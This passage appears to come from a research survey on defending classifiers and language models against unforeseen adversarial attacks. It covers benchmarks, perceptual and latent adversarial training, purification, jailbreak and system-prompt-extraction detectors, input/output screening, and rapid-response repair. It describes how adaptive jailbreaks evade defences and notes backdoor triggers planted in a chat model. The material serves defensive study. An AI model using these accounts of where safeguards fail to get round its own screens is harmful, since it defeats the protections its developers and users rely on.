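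No model can withstand both attacks on these inputs. Changing every number in the class A input by 0.2 gives a first number of 0.8 and a hundred numbers of −0.1. Changing the first number of the class B input by 1.8 gives the same list. Whichever class a model assigns to that list, one of the two attacks succeeds. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that trade-offs between robustness to different kinds of attack must arise in a simple statistical setting.

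This need not be true of photographs. People still recognise most pictures after any one of the fog, snow or warping attacks, so it must be possible for a model to resist all of them to a large extent. Experiments are needed to show whether adversarial training produces such a model.

### Forty-eight models and eight attacks

Kang and colleagues trained 48 image classifiers against eight attacks at a range of strengths, using photographs from 100 classes of ImageNet, a large standard collection. Three of the attacks limited the pixel changes by their $L_\infty$, $L_2$ or $L_1$ norm. The other five used warping, JPEG compression, fog, snow and a pattern of stripes called Gabor noise. For each training image, they picked a wrong label at random and a strength between zero and the maximum, then ran an attack of ten steps (thirty for warping). In the tests, the attacks ran for 200 steps.

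Raw accuracies are hard to compare across attacks, because a strength of 8 means something different for fog than for pixel values. The researchers therefore measured each model against specialists. For attack $A$ at strength $\epsilon_k$, let $\mathrm{ATA}(A,\epsilon_k)$ be the best accuracy that any model reached after training on that same attack. A model's score for unforeseen attack robustness, or UAR, adds up its accuracies at six strengths and divides by the specialists' total:

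$$\mathrm{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\epsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\epsilon_k)}.$$

For the $L_\infty$ attack, the specialists' accuracy fell from 84.6% at a limit of 1 colour step out of 255 to 12.9% at a limit of 32, and averaged 60.5%. A model that averaged 30.2% over the same six strengths would score 50. A score near 100 means the model does about as well as one built with knowledge of the attack.

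Testing at six strengths helps because results at a single strength can mislead. A model trained against $L_2$ changes appeared to resist slight warping well, but tests with stronger warping showed that little of the protection had carried over.

The table gives the results for models trained against the $L_\infty$ attack. The last column is their mean score on six attacks not used in their training: $L_1$, warping, JPEG, fog, snow and Gabor noise.

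| $L_\infty$ limit in training | Accuracy on unaltered images (%) | Score on $L_\infty$ | Score on $L_2$ | Mean score on six unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 86.7 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2 | 46.4 | 54.2 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |

Training against one attack helped with all the others up to a limit of 4, but made things worse beyond 8. Between limits of 4 and 32, the score on the $L_\infty$ attack rose from 72.1 to 88.1 while the mean on unseen attacks fell from 42.3 to 31.8. An engineer who tested only against $L_\infty$ changes would have picked one of the last two models, and an attacker could then have switched to $L_2$ changes. In OpenAI's summary of the work, Kang and colleagues also show that hardening a model against $L_\infty$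 changes first improved its resistance to both $L_\infty$ and $L_1$ attacks, then reduced its resistance to $L_1$ while hardly affecting its resistance to $L_\infty$.

Some of the decline may arise because the more heavily trained models also make more mistakes on unaltered images, which lowers their scores in every test. But this can't explain all of it. Between limits of 4 and 32, accuracy on unaltered images fell by about 16%, while the mean score on unseen attacks fell by about 25%. A model trained against $L_2$ changes had an even lower accuracy of 68.3% on unaltered images, yet still scored 50.5 on the unseen attacks.

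How much protection carries over depends on which attack the model trained on. The next table shows the scores of three models, each heavily trained on a different attack, against $L_\infty$ changes, which were not part of their training.

| Trained against | Score on its own attack | Score on $L_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|
| $L_2$ changes | 88.5 | 79.6 |
| $L_1$ changes | 87 | 59 |
| Warping | 91 | 31 |

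Among models trained against $L_\infty$ or $L_2$ alone, a model trained against $L_2$ did best on the six unseen attacks. Training raised its mean score from 14.0 to 50.7, with gains on every attack except fog. Models tested on the same attack they were trained against all scored above 80, and often above 90, so performance was still much lower on unseen attacks.

In *Adversarial Training on Purification (AToP)*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2024) rate the effect of adversarial training on unseen attacks as roughly zero. That seems too harsh, since even the worst adversarially trained model in the first table scored more than twice as high on unseen attacks as the undefended one. Adversarial training partly protects against attacks it did not include, but training harder against one attack can reduce that protection.

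### A larger benchmark

The expanded 2023 version of this work replaced the scoring and tested many more kinds of model, on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Its benchmark, ImageNet-UA, tests defences on eight visual effects and leaves eleven others for tuning them. Designers may not train on the eight test effects, and they must let the attacker compute gradients, since earlier defences that hid gradients had proved ineffective.

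The new metric is the plain average of a model's accuracies, with no comparison to specialists:

$$\mathrm{UA2}=\frac{1}{8}\sum_{A}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\epsilon_A).$$

The table gives some of Kaufmann and colleagues' results, in per cent, and adds the lowest of each model's eight accuracies. The $L_\infty$ attack in the fourth column has a limit of 4/255. ResNet-50 is an older design than ConvNeXt, ViT and DINOv2.

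| Model | Adversarial training | Unaltered images | $L_\infty$ attack | Average of eight unseen effects | Lowest of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | 76.1 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-50 | $L_\infty$, 8/255 | 54.5 | 38.9 | 10.0 | 0.7 |
| ResNet-50 | $L_2$, 5 | 56.1 | 34.1 | 13.9 | 0.3 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | None | 87.3 | 0.0 | 19.2 | 0.0 |
| ConvNeXt-base | $L_\infty$, 4/255 | 76.1 | 58.0 | 22.3 | 2.5 |
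| ViT-base | $L_\infty$, 4/255 | 76.8 | 57.1 | 25.8 | 8.1 |
| DINOv2 (ViT-large) | None | 86.1 | 15.3 | 27.7 | 14.2 |

A model's score against $L_\infty$ changes is a poor guide to its score on the unseen effects. The ResNet-50 trained against $L_\infty$ changes gets 38.9% right under that attack and 10.0% on the unseen effects. ConvNeXt-V2-large gets 0% right under the $L_\infty$ attack but 19.2% on the unseen effects.

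The two networks in this comparison differ in size, design and training data, so it does not show that $L_\infty$ training did harm. Within a single design, the training helped. It raised ResNet-50's score on the unseen effects from 1.6% to 10.0%, and the score rose steadily as the limit increased from 2/255 to 8/255. A ConvNeXt with 89 million parameters scored 9.7% without adversarial training, while the adversarially trained ConvNeXt-base scored 22.3%. In the 2019 experiment, performance declined only at limits of 16 and 32, which are larger than any that Kaufmann and colleagues used for ResNet-50.

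With random versions of the effects, the ordinary ResNet-50 got 55.2% right and the one trained against $L_\infty$ changes got only 40.6%. Optimizing the effects reversed the order. A developer who tested only with random fog and snow would have concluded that the defence was a mistake.

The metric also assumes that the attacker picks an effect at random. Kaufmann and colleagues define unforeseen robustness as an average over a distribution of adversaries, and that average can hide a complete failure. ConvNeXt-V2-large averages 19.2% because of effects such as warping, where it scores 39.1%, but it gets no images right under the JPEG attack. An attacker who can try all eight effects would use that one. The last column is therefore closer to what the third premise is about, but it is only an upper limit on accuracy against such an attacker, because different effects may fool a model on different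 images. All the adversarially trained models in the table did worst on an effect that lays coloured polygons over the picture.

DINOv2 has the best average and the best minimum, but its figures need caution. One of the paper's tables gives different numbers for it, although 27.7% matches the average of its eight separate results. More seriously, the tests on the eight effects used projected gradient descent, and a better search might lower DINOv2's scores. In another test, with a limit of 4/255, DINOv2 kept 15.3% accuracy under projected gradient descent but 0.0% under AutoAttack, a stronger combination of searches. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 lost only about five percentage points with the same switch.

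### Training on several attacks at once

A defender who knows of several attacks can train on all of them. The inner maximum then runs over the attacks as well as over the changes each one allows:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{A\in\{A_1,\dots,A_k\}}\ \max_{x'\in S_A(x)}L_\theta(x',y)\Big].$$

Kang and colleagues trained models against pairs of attacks, following a rule from Tramèr and Boneh. For each image, the program runs both attacks and updates the weights using whichever result has the higher loss. This takes roughly twice as much computation as training against one attack. With ten-step attacks, two attacks take about 21 gradient calculations per image, and eight would take about 81.

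The extra computation helped very little. The best model trained against $L_\infty$ and $L_2$ together scored 50.9 on the six unseen attacks, compared with 50.7 for the best model trained against $L_2$ alone. Training against other pairs lowered scores even on the attacks used in training.

| Trained against | Score on $L_\infty$ | Score on the other attack |
|---|---|---|
| $L_1$ | 59 | 87 |
| $L_\infty$ and $L_1$ | 44 | 62 |
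| Slight warping | 37 | 68 |
| $L_\infty$ and slight warping | 68 | 63 |
| Strong warping | 31 | 91 |
| $L_\infty$ and strong warping | 69 | 43 |

With slight warping, joint training worked reasonably well. The model lost five points on warping and scored 68 on $L_\infty$ changes, close to the 72.1 of a model trained against that attack alone at the same limit. At higher strengths, the jointly trained model fell much further behind. It scored 43 on warping and 69 on $L_\infty$ changes, while models trained against each attack alone scored 91 and 89.1.

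The result for $L_1$ is stranger, because adding the $L_\infty$ attack to the training lowered the score on the $L_\infty$ attack itself from 59 to 44. The model trained only against $L_1$ did better on both attacks, so a better solution exists and the combined training evidently failed to find it. The attacks may therefore conflict less than these figures suggest.

Better procedures might therefore recover some of what was lost. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, merged the separate attacks into a single search. At each step, the search tries one move under each norm and keeps the one that raises the model's loss most, so a single attack can use several norms in turn.

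Another method, Meta Noise Generation, trains a second network to produce perturbations, aiming to make a model resist several $L_p$ attacks at once. Kaufmann and colleagues tested it on the CIFAR-10 version of their benchmark, which uses small photographs. A model trained this way classified 51.1% of images correctly under the eight unseen effects, compared with 39.8% for a model trained against $L_\infty$ changes and 7.4% for one with no adversarial training. It was also slightly more accurate than the $L_\infty$ model on unaltered images. Training on several attacks can therefore improve resistance to attacks of a different kind, at least on small images. They left the test on full ImageNet for later work.

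Multi-attack training still requires the defender to list the attacks. Perceptual adversarial training, a method designed for unseen attacks, tries to avoid needing a list by limiting how different an altered image can look from the original to a person.

### Go programs and newly trained opponents

What counts as a fair attack is much clearer in the board game Go than it is for images, because the attacker may play any legal move and the rules decide who has won. The best Go programs also play far better than any person, so general weakness at the game can't explain a failure.

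Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, studied Go programs that lose to opponents trained specifically to beat them. In the best-known exploit, the cyclic attack, the adversary gets the program to build a large ring of connected stones and then captures it. The researchers tried three defences: training the program on positions set up to show the attack, repeated rounds of training against adversaries, and a different network design. Some protected the program against known attacks, but none withstood a new adversary trained against the finished program.

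The repeated rounds matter most for the argument because they show that adding each new attack to the training data may not stop the next one. In Go, the researchers could do this without waiting for real attackers, and a new adversary still succeeded. Most of the successful new attacks were variants of the cyclic one, so the defence did not work reliably even within a single family of attacks.

Go is only one game, and a longer series of rounds might have done better. Patching after each attack can also be good enough for systems that recover easily from failures, such as spam filters.

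### Held-out attacks on language models

For language models, researchers usually measure how well a defence carries over to new attacks by leaving one family of attacks out of the training data and then testing on it. Results from 2025 and 2026 vary widely, and the favourable ones need to be checked carefully against how the tests were set up.

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) presents AdvGuard, a detector for attempts to make a model reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions from the developer. The evaluation left each of four attack families out of training in turn. On average, the detector caught 99.98% of the prompts from the missing family and raised no false alarms on harmless prompts. All four families have the same goal, however, so a new one may be easier to recognise than a new kind of jailbreak would be.

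A defence for models that read both images and text also worked well on jailbreaks it was not built from. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) estimates a direction in the model's activations that separates successful jailbreaks from refused requests. The researchers estimated it from one collection of jailbreaks and tested the defence on others. Attack success rates stayed within 1.7 percentage points of those with the original direction, whichever collection they used. They also estimated the direction from 50 jailbreaks and 50 refusals in a single category of harm, and the average results on the other four categories changed by at most 1.8 points. This is good evidence that the defence does not depend on the details of one collection, though a new collection may not contain new kinds of jailbreak.

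*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) gives a reason to distrust many high scores. The researchers trained simple classifiers on the activations of four language models, using 18 datasets of prompt attacks and harmless text. The usual test holds back a random part of every dataset, so the classifier has already seen other examples from the same source. Their stricter test held back a whole dataset. The AUC, which is the probability that the classifier scores a random attack higher than a random harmless prompt, was 8.0 to 16.5 points higher in the usual test than in the stricter one. For individual datasets, the gap in accuracy ranged from 1 to 25 points.

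Much of the gap came from shortcuts. Each dataset has its own style and formatting, and a classifier trained to identify which dataset a prompt came from was right 96.6% of the time. Between 28% and 44% of the features that mattered most for detecting attacks depended on the dataset. A detector can therefore appear to recognise attacks when it has partly learned which datasets contain them.

The AdvGuard evaluation held out whole families of attack, but it divided one pool of harmless prompts between training and testing. A detector that had learned what those harmless prompts look like could score very well by flagging everything else, including new families of attack. The evaluation doesn't show whether AdvGuard does this. Testing it on a second, unrelated pool of harmless prompts would help settle the question.

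How well a defence detects a new attack seems to depend much on how similar the attack is to those in its training data. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) tested a text classifier on types of jailbreak left out of its training data. Detection was nearly perfect for three types that belonged to one larger group, because other members of the group remained in the training data. It fell most for appeals to ethics, the type least like the rest. Differences in the amount of training data explain part of this pattern.

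The choice of training attacks also matters. *Beyond Surface-Level Detection* (2025) describes a defence that trains a language model on two or three of five jailbreak methods, teaching it to reason about the basic operations from which jailbreaks are built. The paper reports good results against four unseen types. But some training combinations carried over much less than others, and the defence did better on unseen strategies related to the ones it had learned. One would expect this if families of jailbreak share some weaknesses but no single weakness underlies them all.

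Comparisons of defences have found that protection is uneven. According to *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), one earlier study ran 19 attacks against 9 defences, another ran 9 attacks against 9 defences, and neither found a defence that was best overall.

A fixed set of held-out prompts also tests only part of the argument. The prompts come from an attack family that is new to the defence, but they do not change in response to it, whereas a real attacker would choose prompts after the defence was in place. The tests on AdvGuard, the image-and-text defence, the 18 datasets and the jailbreak types were all static in this sense.

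*AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports both held-out and adaptive tests of a single defence. The defence learns to turn the output of a fifth of a language model's attention heads up or down, by an amount that depends on the prompt, without changing the model's weights. Attention heads are the parts of the model that combine information from different positions in the text. The main experiment used only 30 training examples, of which 15 were harmless and the rest were five plain harmful requests, five jailbreaks written by people and five strings found by gradient-guided search.

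The static test had 2,115 harmful prompts from nine kinds of attack, six of which were absent from training. On average across five language models, the defence raised the share of these prompts rejected from about 71% to 96.58%, and the defended models still answered 97.68% of ordinary requests. The rejection rates include the three kinds of attack that were in training, so they don't measure only how well the defence works against new ones.

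The adaptive test used two automated attacks. One searched for strings directly against the defended model, and the other had a second language model revise its prompts after reading the defended model's replies. The defence still helped a great deal, with an average rejection rate of 85.23%, compared with about 59% for the undefended models under the same attacks. But 14.8% of attacks got through, about four times the 3.4% in the static test. Adaptation may not account for all of this difference, because the defence in the adaptive test had been trained only on plain harmful requests, not on jailbreaks.

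The average also hides differences between models. Against the string search, the defended version of Llama 3.1 rejected 98.30% of the attacks, while the defended version of DeepSeek rejected 71.49%. Someone choosing the defence based on the average might be using a model on which it works much less well.

An attacker who fails once can usually try again with another request or method. Five independent attempts, each with a 14.8% chance of success, would have about a 55% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, so the chance could be lower if the model refuses the same request every time, or higher if the attacker learns from each refusal. Both automated attacks were general methods aimed at the defended model, and an attacker who worked out how the defence adjusts the attention heads might do better.

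## Which methods aim at unseen attacks, and how far do they get?

Training against one kind of attack only partly protects against others, so researchers have looked for defences that do not depend on a list of attacks. Some train the model on a broader set of changes to its inputs or make its internal calculations steadier. Others leave the model unchanged and clean or screen its inputs. A developer can also accept that some attacks will succeed and focus on repairing the system quickly. In most tests of these methods, an "unseen" attack is one that the defence was not trained on, although the researchers usually knew beforehand which attacks they would test.

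### Training on changes that people would not notice

A defender of an image classifier would ideally train on every altered picture that a person cannot tell from the original. Nobody has a formula for what people notice, so Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, used a neural network as a stand-in for the human eye. Their method passes both pictures through an image-recognition network and compares the activations at every layer. If $\phi(x)$ is the full list of activations for picture $x$, rescaled so that large layers do not dominate, the distance between two pictures is

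$$d(x,x')=\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x')\rVert_2.$$

The perturbation set contains every $x'$ with $d(x,x')\le\epsilon$, and adversarial training then works as before. The search is harder, because a program cannot simply reset each pixel to a limit when the limit depends on a network. Their strongest attack instead looks for the $x'$ that makes

$$L(x',y)-\lambda\max\big(0,\ d(x,x')-\epsilon\big)$$

as large as possible. The penalty is zero within the limit and grows steadily outside it, and the attack adjusts $\lambda$ until the result is close enough to the original.

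To check how well the distance computed by AlexNet stands in for human judgment, Laidlaw and colleagues showed people pairs of pictures for one second each and asked whether the two were the same. They used seven kinds of attack at three strengths. The share of pairs that people called different had a correlation of 0.94 with the AlexNet distance.

The table shows their results on 100 ImageNet classes, as percentages. The five test attacks are $L_\infty$ changes, $L_2$ changes, JPEG compression, warping and recolouring. The fourth column excludes attacks the model trained on.

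| Training | Unaltered images | Right under all five attacks | Mean on unseen attacks | Perceptual attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| $L_\infty$ changes | 81.7 | 0.5 | 11.3 | 0.0 |
| $L_2$ changes | 75.3 | 12.3 | 31.5 | 0.5 |
| Perceptual | 72.6 | 32.5 | 46.4 | 2.4 |

Perceptual training more than doubled the share of images classified correctly under all five attacks, without using any of the five in training. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it also did better than training on four attacks at once. The better of two perceptually trained models classified 27.8% of images correctly under all four attacks, compared with 21.4% for the model trained on them, and took a quarter of the time to train. It was less accurate on unaltered images, though, at 71.6% compared with 84.0%.

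Laidlaw and colleagues explain the gain by measuring how far different attacks move an image. Warping and recolouring that people find equally noticeable can differ greatly in size under an $L_p$ norm, so a limit large enough to cover both would also allow ruined images. The network's distance gives them similar sizes, so one moderate limit covers both.

The main objection comes from the last column, where the perceptual attack reduces the perceptually trained model's accuracy to 2.4%. The model is therefore not robust even within the set it trained on. The set also leaves out attacks that people can see, such as a bright sticker on part of the picture. Most of the five test attacks lie largely inside the set, so they are less new to the model than the word "unseen" suggests.

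### Penalizing features that change under attack

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal noticed this problem and gave a stricter definition in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022). Let $S(x)$ be the changes the defender uses in training and $T(x)$ the changes the real attacker can make. The adversary is foreseen if $T(x)$ lies inside $S(x)$ for almost every input. It is unforeseen if $T(x)$ contains everything in $S(x)$ and more.

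The adversarial risk $L_N(f)$ is the average worst-case loss under a perturbation set $N$, which adversarial training tries to lower. $L_T(f)$ cannot exceed $L_S(f)$ if the adversary is foreseen, so low risk in training ensures low risk against that adversary. If the adversary is unforeseen, $L_T(f)$ is at least as high as $L_S(f)$, and the defender needs to know how much higher.

If a defender trains on small pixel changes and the attacker can only warp images, neither set of changes contains the other, so the attacker is neither foreseen nor unforeseen under the definition. Dai and colleagues therefore test models against an attacker who can use either the training attack or a new one.

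Their bound splits the model into a feature extractor $h$, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a classifier $g$, which turns those numbers into scores for each label. The variation of $h$ is the average of the largest difference that the allowed changes can make to the features:

$$V(h,N)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{x_1,x_2\in N(x)}\lVert h(x_1)-h(x_2)\rVert_2\Big].$$

Suppose a difference of size $r$ in the features changes the scores by at most $\sigma r$, and a difference of size $r$ in the scores changes the loss by at most $\rho r$. Take the worst image in $T(x)$ and the worst in $S(x)$. Both belong to $T(x)$, so the distance between their features cannot exceed the maximum in the definition of $V(h,T)$. Averaging over images gives

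$$L_T(f)-L_S(f)\le\rho\,\sigma\,V(h,T).$$

In words, a model whose features hardly move under the attacker's changes cannot lose much when the attacker switches to them. The defender does not know $T$, however, and so cannot compute the right-hand side. Dai and colleagues get around this with an expansion function $s$, which must satisfy

$$V(h,T)\le s\big(V(h,S)\big)$$

for every feature extractor the model could use. It must also rise with its input and approach zero as the input does. If such a function exists, the defender can lower the bound by reducing the variation under the training attack, without knowing what the attacker will do.

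The bound doesn't help when no such function exists. For example, if a defender trains only on unaltered images, the variation in training is zero for every model, however much an attacker can change its features. The bound can also fail in this way with real training attacks. Suppose an input has two numbers, the training attack changes only the first, and the attacker can raise or lower either by up to 0.1. A feature equal to ten times the second number has zero variation in training but a variation of 2 under attack. Scaling up that feature can make its variation under attack arbitrarily large, while its variation in training stays at zero.

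Dai and colleagues proved that, for linear features, an expansion function exists between $L_p$ attacks if there is a limit on how unevenly the features respond to different directions of change. That condition rules out features like the one above, which ignore some directions and respond strongly to others. For deep networks, they have measurements but no proof. They computed the variation of 315 saved versions of trained networks for each training attack, and in every comparison the results lay under a straight line with a fairly small slope. The comparisons covered only $L_\infty$ and $L_2$ changes, and the researchers warn that the bound can be too loose to predict how much accuracy a model will lose.

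The resulting method adds the variation under the training attack to the loss as a penalty. The table shows its effect on CIFAR-10, in per cent. In the last two columns, the attacker can choose the most harmful attack for each image. In the last column, the choices also include larger $L_\infty$ and $L_2$ changes and recolouring.

| Network and training attack | Penalty | Unaltered images | Training attack | Training attack or warping | Any of the attacks |
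|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, $L_2$ | No | 88.5 | 66.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| ResNet-18, $L_2$ | Yes | 85.2 | 67.4 | 34.4 | 11.8 |
| ResNet-18, $L_\infty$ | No | 82.8 | 47.5 | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| ResNet-18, $L_\infty$ | Yes | 72.9 | 48.8 | 18.6 | 12.6 |
| WideResNet-28-10, $L_\infty$ | No | 85.9 | 49.9 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| WideResNet-28-10, $L_\infty$ | Yes | 72.7 | 49.9 | 25.3 | 14.7 |

The penalty helped against warping, which the proof for linear features does not cover. It did not lower accuracy under the training attack, but the models trained against $L_\infty$ changes lost 10 to 13 points of accuracy on unaltered images. Even the best model in the table fails on about 85% of images when the attacker can choose. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, none of the penalized models classified more than 3.5% of images correctly under the same condition.

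Adding the penalty to perceptual training partly corrected that method's weakness. With the looser of two training limits, accuracy under the perceptual attack rose from 9.8% to 30.8%, but accuracy when the attacker could choose among four other attacks rose only from 27.8% to 28.8%. With the tighter limit, the first figure rose from 2.2% to 29.7% and the second from 2.1% to 24.9%, although accuracy under $L_\infty$ changes fell by about seven points.

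### Disturbing the model from the inside

*Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (2019) reports that networks trained on attacked images resisted changes to their input, but that small changes to their inner layers still fooled them easily. Training the inner layers against such changes made the whole network more robust.

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, applied this idea to attacks that the developer has not thought of. Their method lets the early layers process an ordinary input and then adds the worst small change to the result. If $h$ is the part of the model before the chosen layer, $g$ the part after it and $\ell$ the loss, training looks for weights that solve

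$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_p\le\epsilon}\ell\big(g(h(x)+\delta),y\big)\Big].$$

The changes made to a hidden layer's activations need not be ones a real attacker could produce. The reasoning is that fog, warping and recolouring change pixels in very different ways but may have similar effects a few layers further on. If a foggy picture moves the activations at that layer by less than $\epsilon$, a model that withstands every change smaller than $\epsilon$ there will also withstand the fog. Some of these changes correspond to no possible input, so the model is also trained against attacks that could never happen.

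Casper and colleagues tested an ImageNet classifier on 18 visual effects from the collection of Kaufmann and colleagues, none of which they used in training. Because a stronger defence can reduce accuracy on ordinary images, they trained many versions and drew a curve of the best trade-offs. Training with disturbances to an inner layer gave a better curve than training with pixel attacks, and its improvement in the area under the curve was 68% greater. Most versions trained on pixel attacks became worse at withstanding the 18 effects, though some improved.

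The gains on text were smaller. On human-written attacks, a classifier for descriptions of people being injured gained about 1% more area than one trained with changes to its word embeddings. With Llama 2, a chat model from 2023, the researchers measured how well the training removed harmful text and hidden triggers that they had planted. It removed harmful text as well as or better than training with embedding changes. Its effect on the triggers depended on the dataset, and some settings entrenched a trigger further. The researchers did not test jailbreaks. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) describes a later version of the method, which aims the disturbances at particular harmful behaviours.

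The choice of layer strongly affects the results. Casper and colleagues found good layers by trying several and comparing accuracy on clean and attacked data, which a developer facing an unknown attack could not do in the same way. The size of a disturbance is also hard to interpret, whereas a limit of 8 colour steps has an obvious meaning.

Recent defences for language models adjust the model's activations while it runs. The AttentionSwitch study by Obidov and colleagues (see the previous section for its held-out and adaptive results) also compares several defences trained on the same 30 examples. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 as percentages. "Wrongly refused" is the share of 250 harmless prompts with alarming wording that the model would not answer, and the last column is the score on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

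| Defence | Attacks rejected | Ordinary requests answered | Wrongly refused | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5 | 99.4 | 7.6 | 53.1 |
| AttentionSwitch | 99.6 | 98.0 | 13.2 | 53.6 |
| ASGuard, fixed adjustment of attention heads | 90.0 | 99.4 | 9.6 | 52.8 |
| DDPO, a learned addition to one layer's input | 97.0 | 97.8 | 8.8 | 42.7 |
| Retraining all weights | 98.7 | 4.4 | 98.8 | 24.2 |

The model with all its weights retrained rejected nearly all attacks because it rejected nearly everything, and its knowledge score fell to the level of guessing. AttentionSwitch avoided this, but the share of harmless prompts it wrongly refused rose from 7.6% to 13.2%.

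### Cleaning the input first

Purification leaves the classifier as it is and tries to remove the attack from the picture. A typical system first damages the picture on purpose, by adding random noise or blanking out small patches. A generative model, trained to restore damaged pictures, then produces a clean version for the classifier. If $\eta$ is the noise, $m$ the pattern of blanked patches, $g$ the generative model and $f$ the classifier, the output is

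$$f\big(g(m\odot(x+\eta))\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two images pixel by pixel. The damage disrupts the attacker's pattern whichever method produced it, which is why purification might work against unseen attacks.

Lin and colleagues added a training step in which the generative model learns from attacked images while the classifier's weights stay fixed. They made those images using only the fast gradient sign method, then tested with stronger searches, $L_2$ changes and warping. The figures below are percentages for CIFAR-10. DiffPure is an earlier purifier based on a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step.

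| Defence | Unaltered images | $L_\infty$ changes | $L_2$ changes | Warping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on $L_\infty$ attacks | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 |
| Perceptual training | 82.4 | 30.2 | 34.9 | 46.4 |
| DiffPure | 88.2 | 70.0 | 70.9 | 55.0 |
| Lin and colleagues | 89.1 | 71.2 | 73.4 | 56.4 |

Against $L_\infty$ and $L_2$ changes, both purifiers did far better than the other defences in the table, and they were also more accurate on unaltered images. The more robust of the two perceptually trained CIFAR-10 models, which the table leaves out, did better than both purifiers against warping, with 64.5% accuracy, but it got only 71.6% on unaltered images. Lin and colleagues' small lead over DiffPure means little, because they tested attacks on 512 randomly chosen images, which leaves an uncertainty of about four percentage points either way.

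The defense works less well if it damages the image too little or too much. In another test, blanking patches without adding noise left accuracy at 93.4% on unaltered images but only 36.7% under projected gradient descent. Adding noise changed these figures to 90.0% and 84.6%. Regenerating every pixel, which was more destructive still, lowered them to 80.0% and 72.1% because it also destroyed parts of the picture that the classifier needed.

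The high scores may overstate robustness. The random damage changes every time, and the generative model's gradients can mislead an attack, so a search may miss harmful inputs. Lin and colleagues took some precautions, such as averaging over repeated random draws and replacing the purifier's gradient with a simple approximation. But earlier defences that made gradients hard to use often failed once someone designed an attack for them, so the designers' own tests are weak evidence of robustness.

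Purification can also be slow. In one comparison, generating 1,000 images and training on them took 144 minutes with a diffusion model and 62 seconds with a simpler generator. Purification has no obvious equivalent for jailbreaks in ordinary prose, because the generative model restores a picture by making it more like natural pictures, and a fluent request already looks like natural text.

### Screening inputs and outputs

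A developer can use a separate classifier to block suspicious requests before they reach a language model, or harmful answers before they reach the user. Llama Guard 2, for example, is a language model with eight billion parameters that can screen messages for other systems. The developer can retrain such a classifier without changing the main model.

An input screen adds little delay and lets the system display its answer as it writes. An output screen can check for harm more directly, so it can detect instructions for a weapon even when the trick that produced them is unfamiliar. But it must either delay the answer until there is enough text to classify or let some of it through, and it can miss a harmful answer in a disguised form.

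When both screens are used, an attacker will look for inputs that both miss, so their mistakes may coincide far more often than they would by chance. If the mistakes were unrelated, two screens that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss only 1%. False alarms also limit how strict a screen can be. On a service with a million harmless requests a day, a screen that wrongly blocks 1% of them rejects 10,000 a day.

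A screening classifier is itself a trained model, so it has the same trouble with new kinds of attack. The detectors in the previous section did well on unfamiliar jailbreaks mainly when these resembled ones in the training data. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) screened inputs with Llama Guard 2 and found that six known strategies could still produce jailbreaks, although they had to adapt one first. Their approach was to update the screen after each new attack.

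### Repair after a successful attack

In the position paper *Towards Resilience Against Adversarial Examples*, Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024) argue that no single model is likely to withstand every future attack. They cite a benchmark on which the best defence against multiple or unforeseen attacks classified only 3.3% of images correctly under the attack most effective against it. They therefore conclude that a defence should include a way to recover, which they call adversarial resilience.

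Their definition follows the attacker's knowledge over time. Let $K(t)$ be the kinds of attack the attacker knows at time $t$, $M_t$ the model in use, and $L(M,K)$ the model's error under those attacks. When a new attack appears at time $t'$, a resilient defence must meet four conditions.

- Error on older attacks stays below a limit $\delta_k$.
- Error on the new attack may be higher, but stays below a looser limit $\delta_u$.
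- After a short repair time $\Delta t$, error on the new attack is also below $\delta_k$.
- Error on ordinary inputs stays low throughout.

The third condition, written out, is

$$L\big(M_{t'+\Delta t},\,K(t')\big)\le\delta_k.$$

The defender gets no description of the new attack method and learns only from the attacked inputs that reach the system. The second condition requires some protection from the start, so a defence that fails completely until it is repaired does not qualify.

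Peng and colleagues tested how few examples of a jailbreak strategy are needed to defend against it. They gave a language model a successful jailbreak and had it write similar ones for other harmful requests. They then retrained the input screen on 1,000 of these attempts per strategy, plus harmless requests. With one observed example of each strategy, attack success fell by 99.6% on new jailbreaks of the same kind and by 93.6% on altered versions of the strategy, averaged over three language models from 2023 and 2024. The refusal rate on harmless requests rose only slightly.

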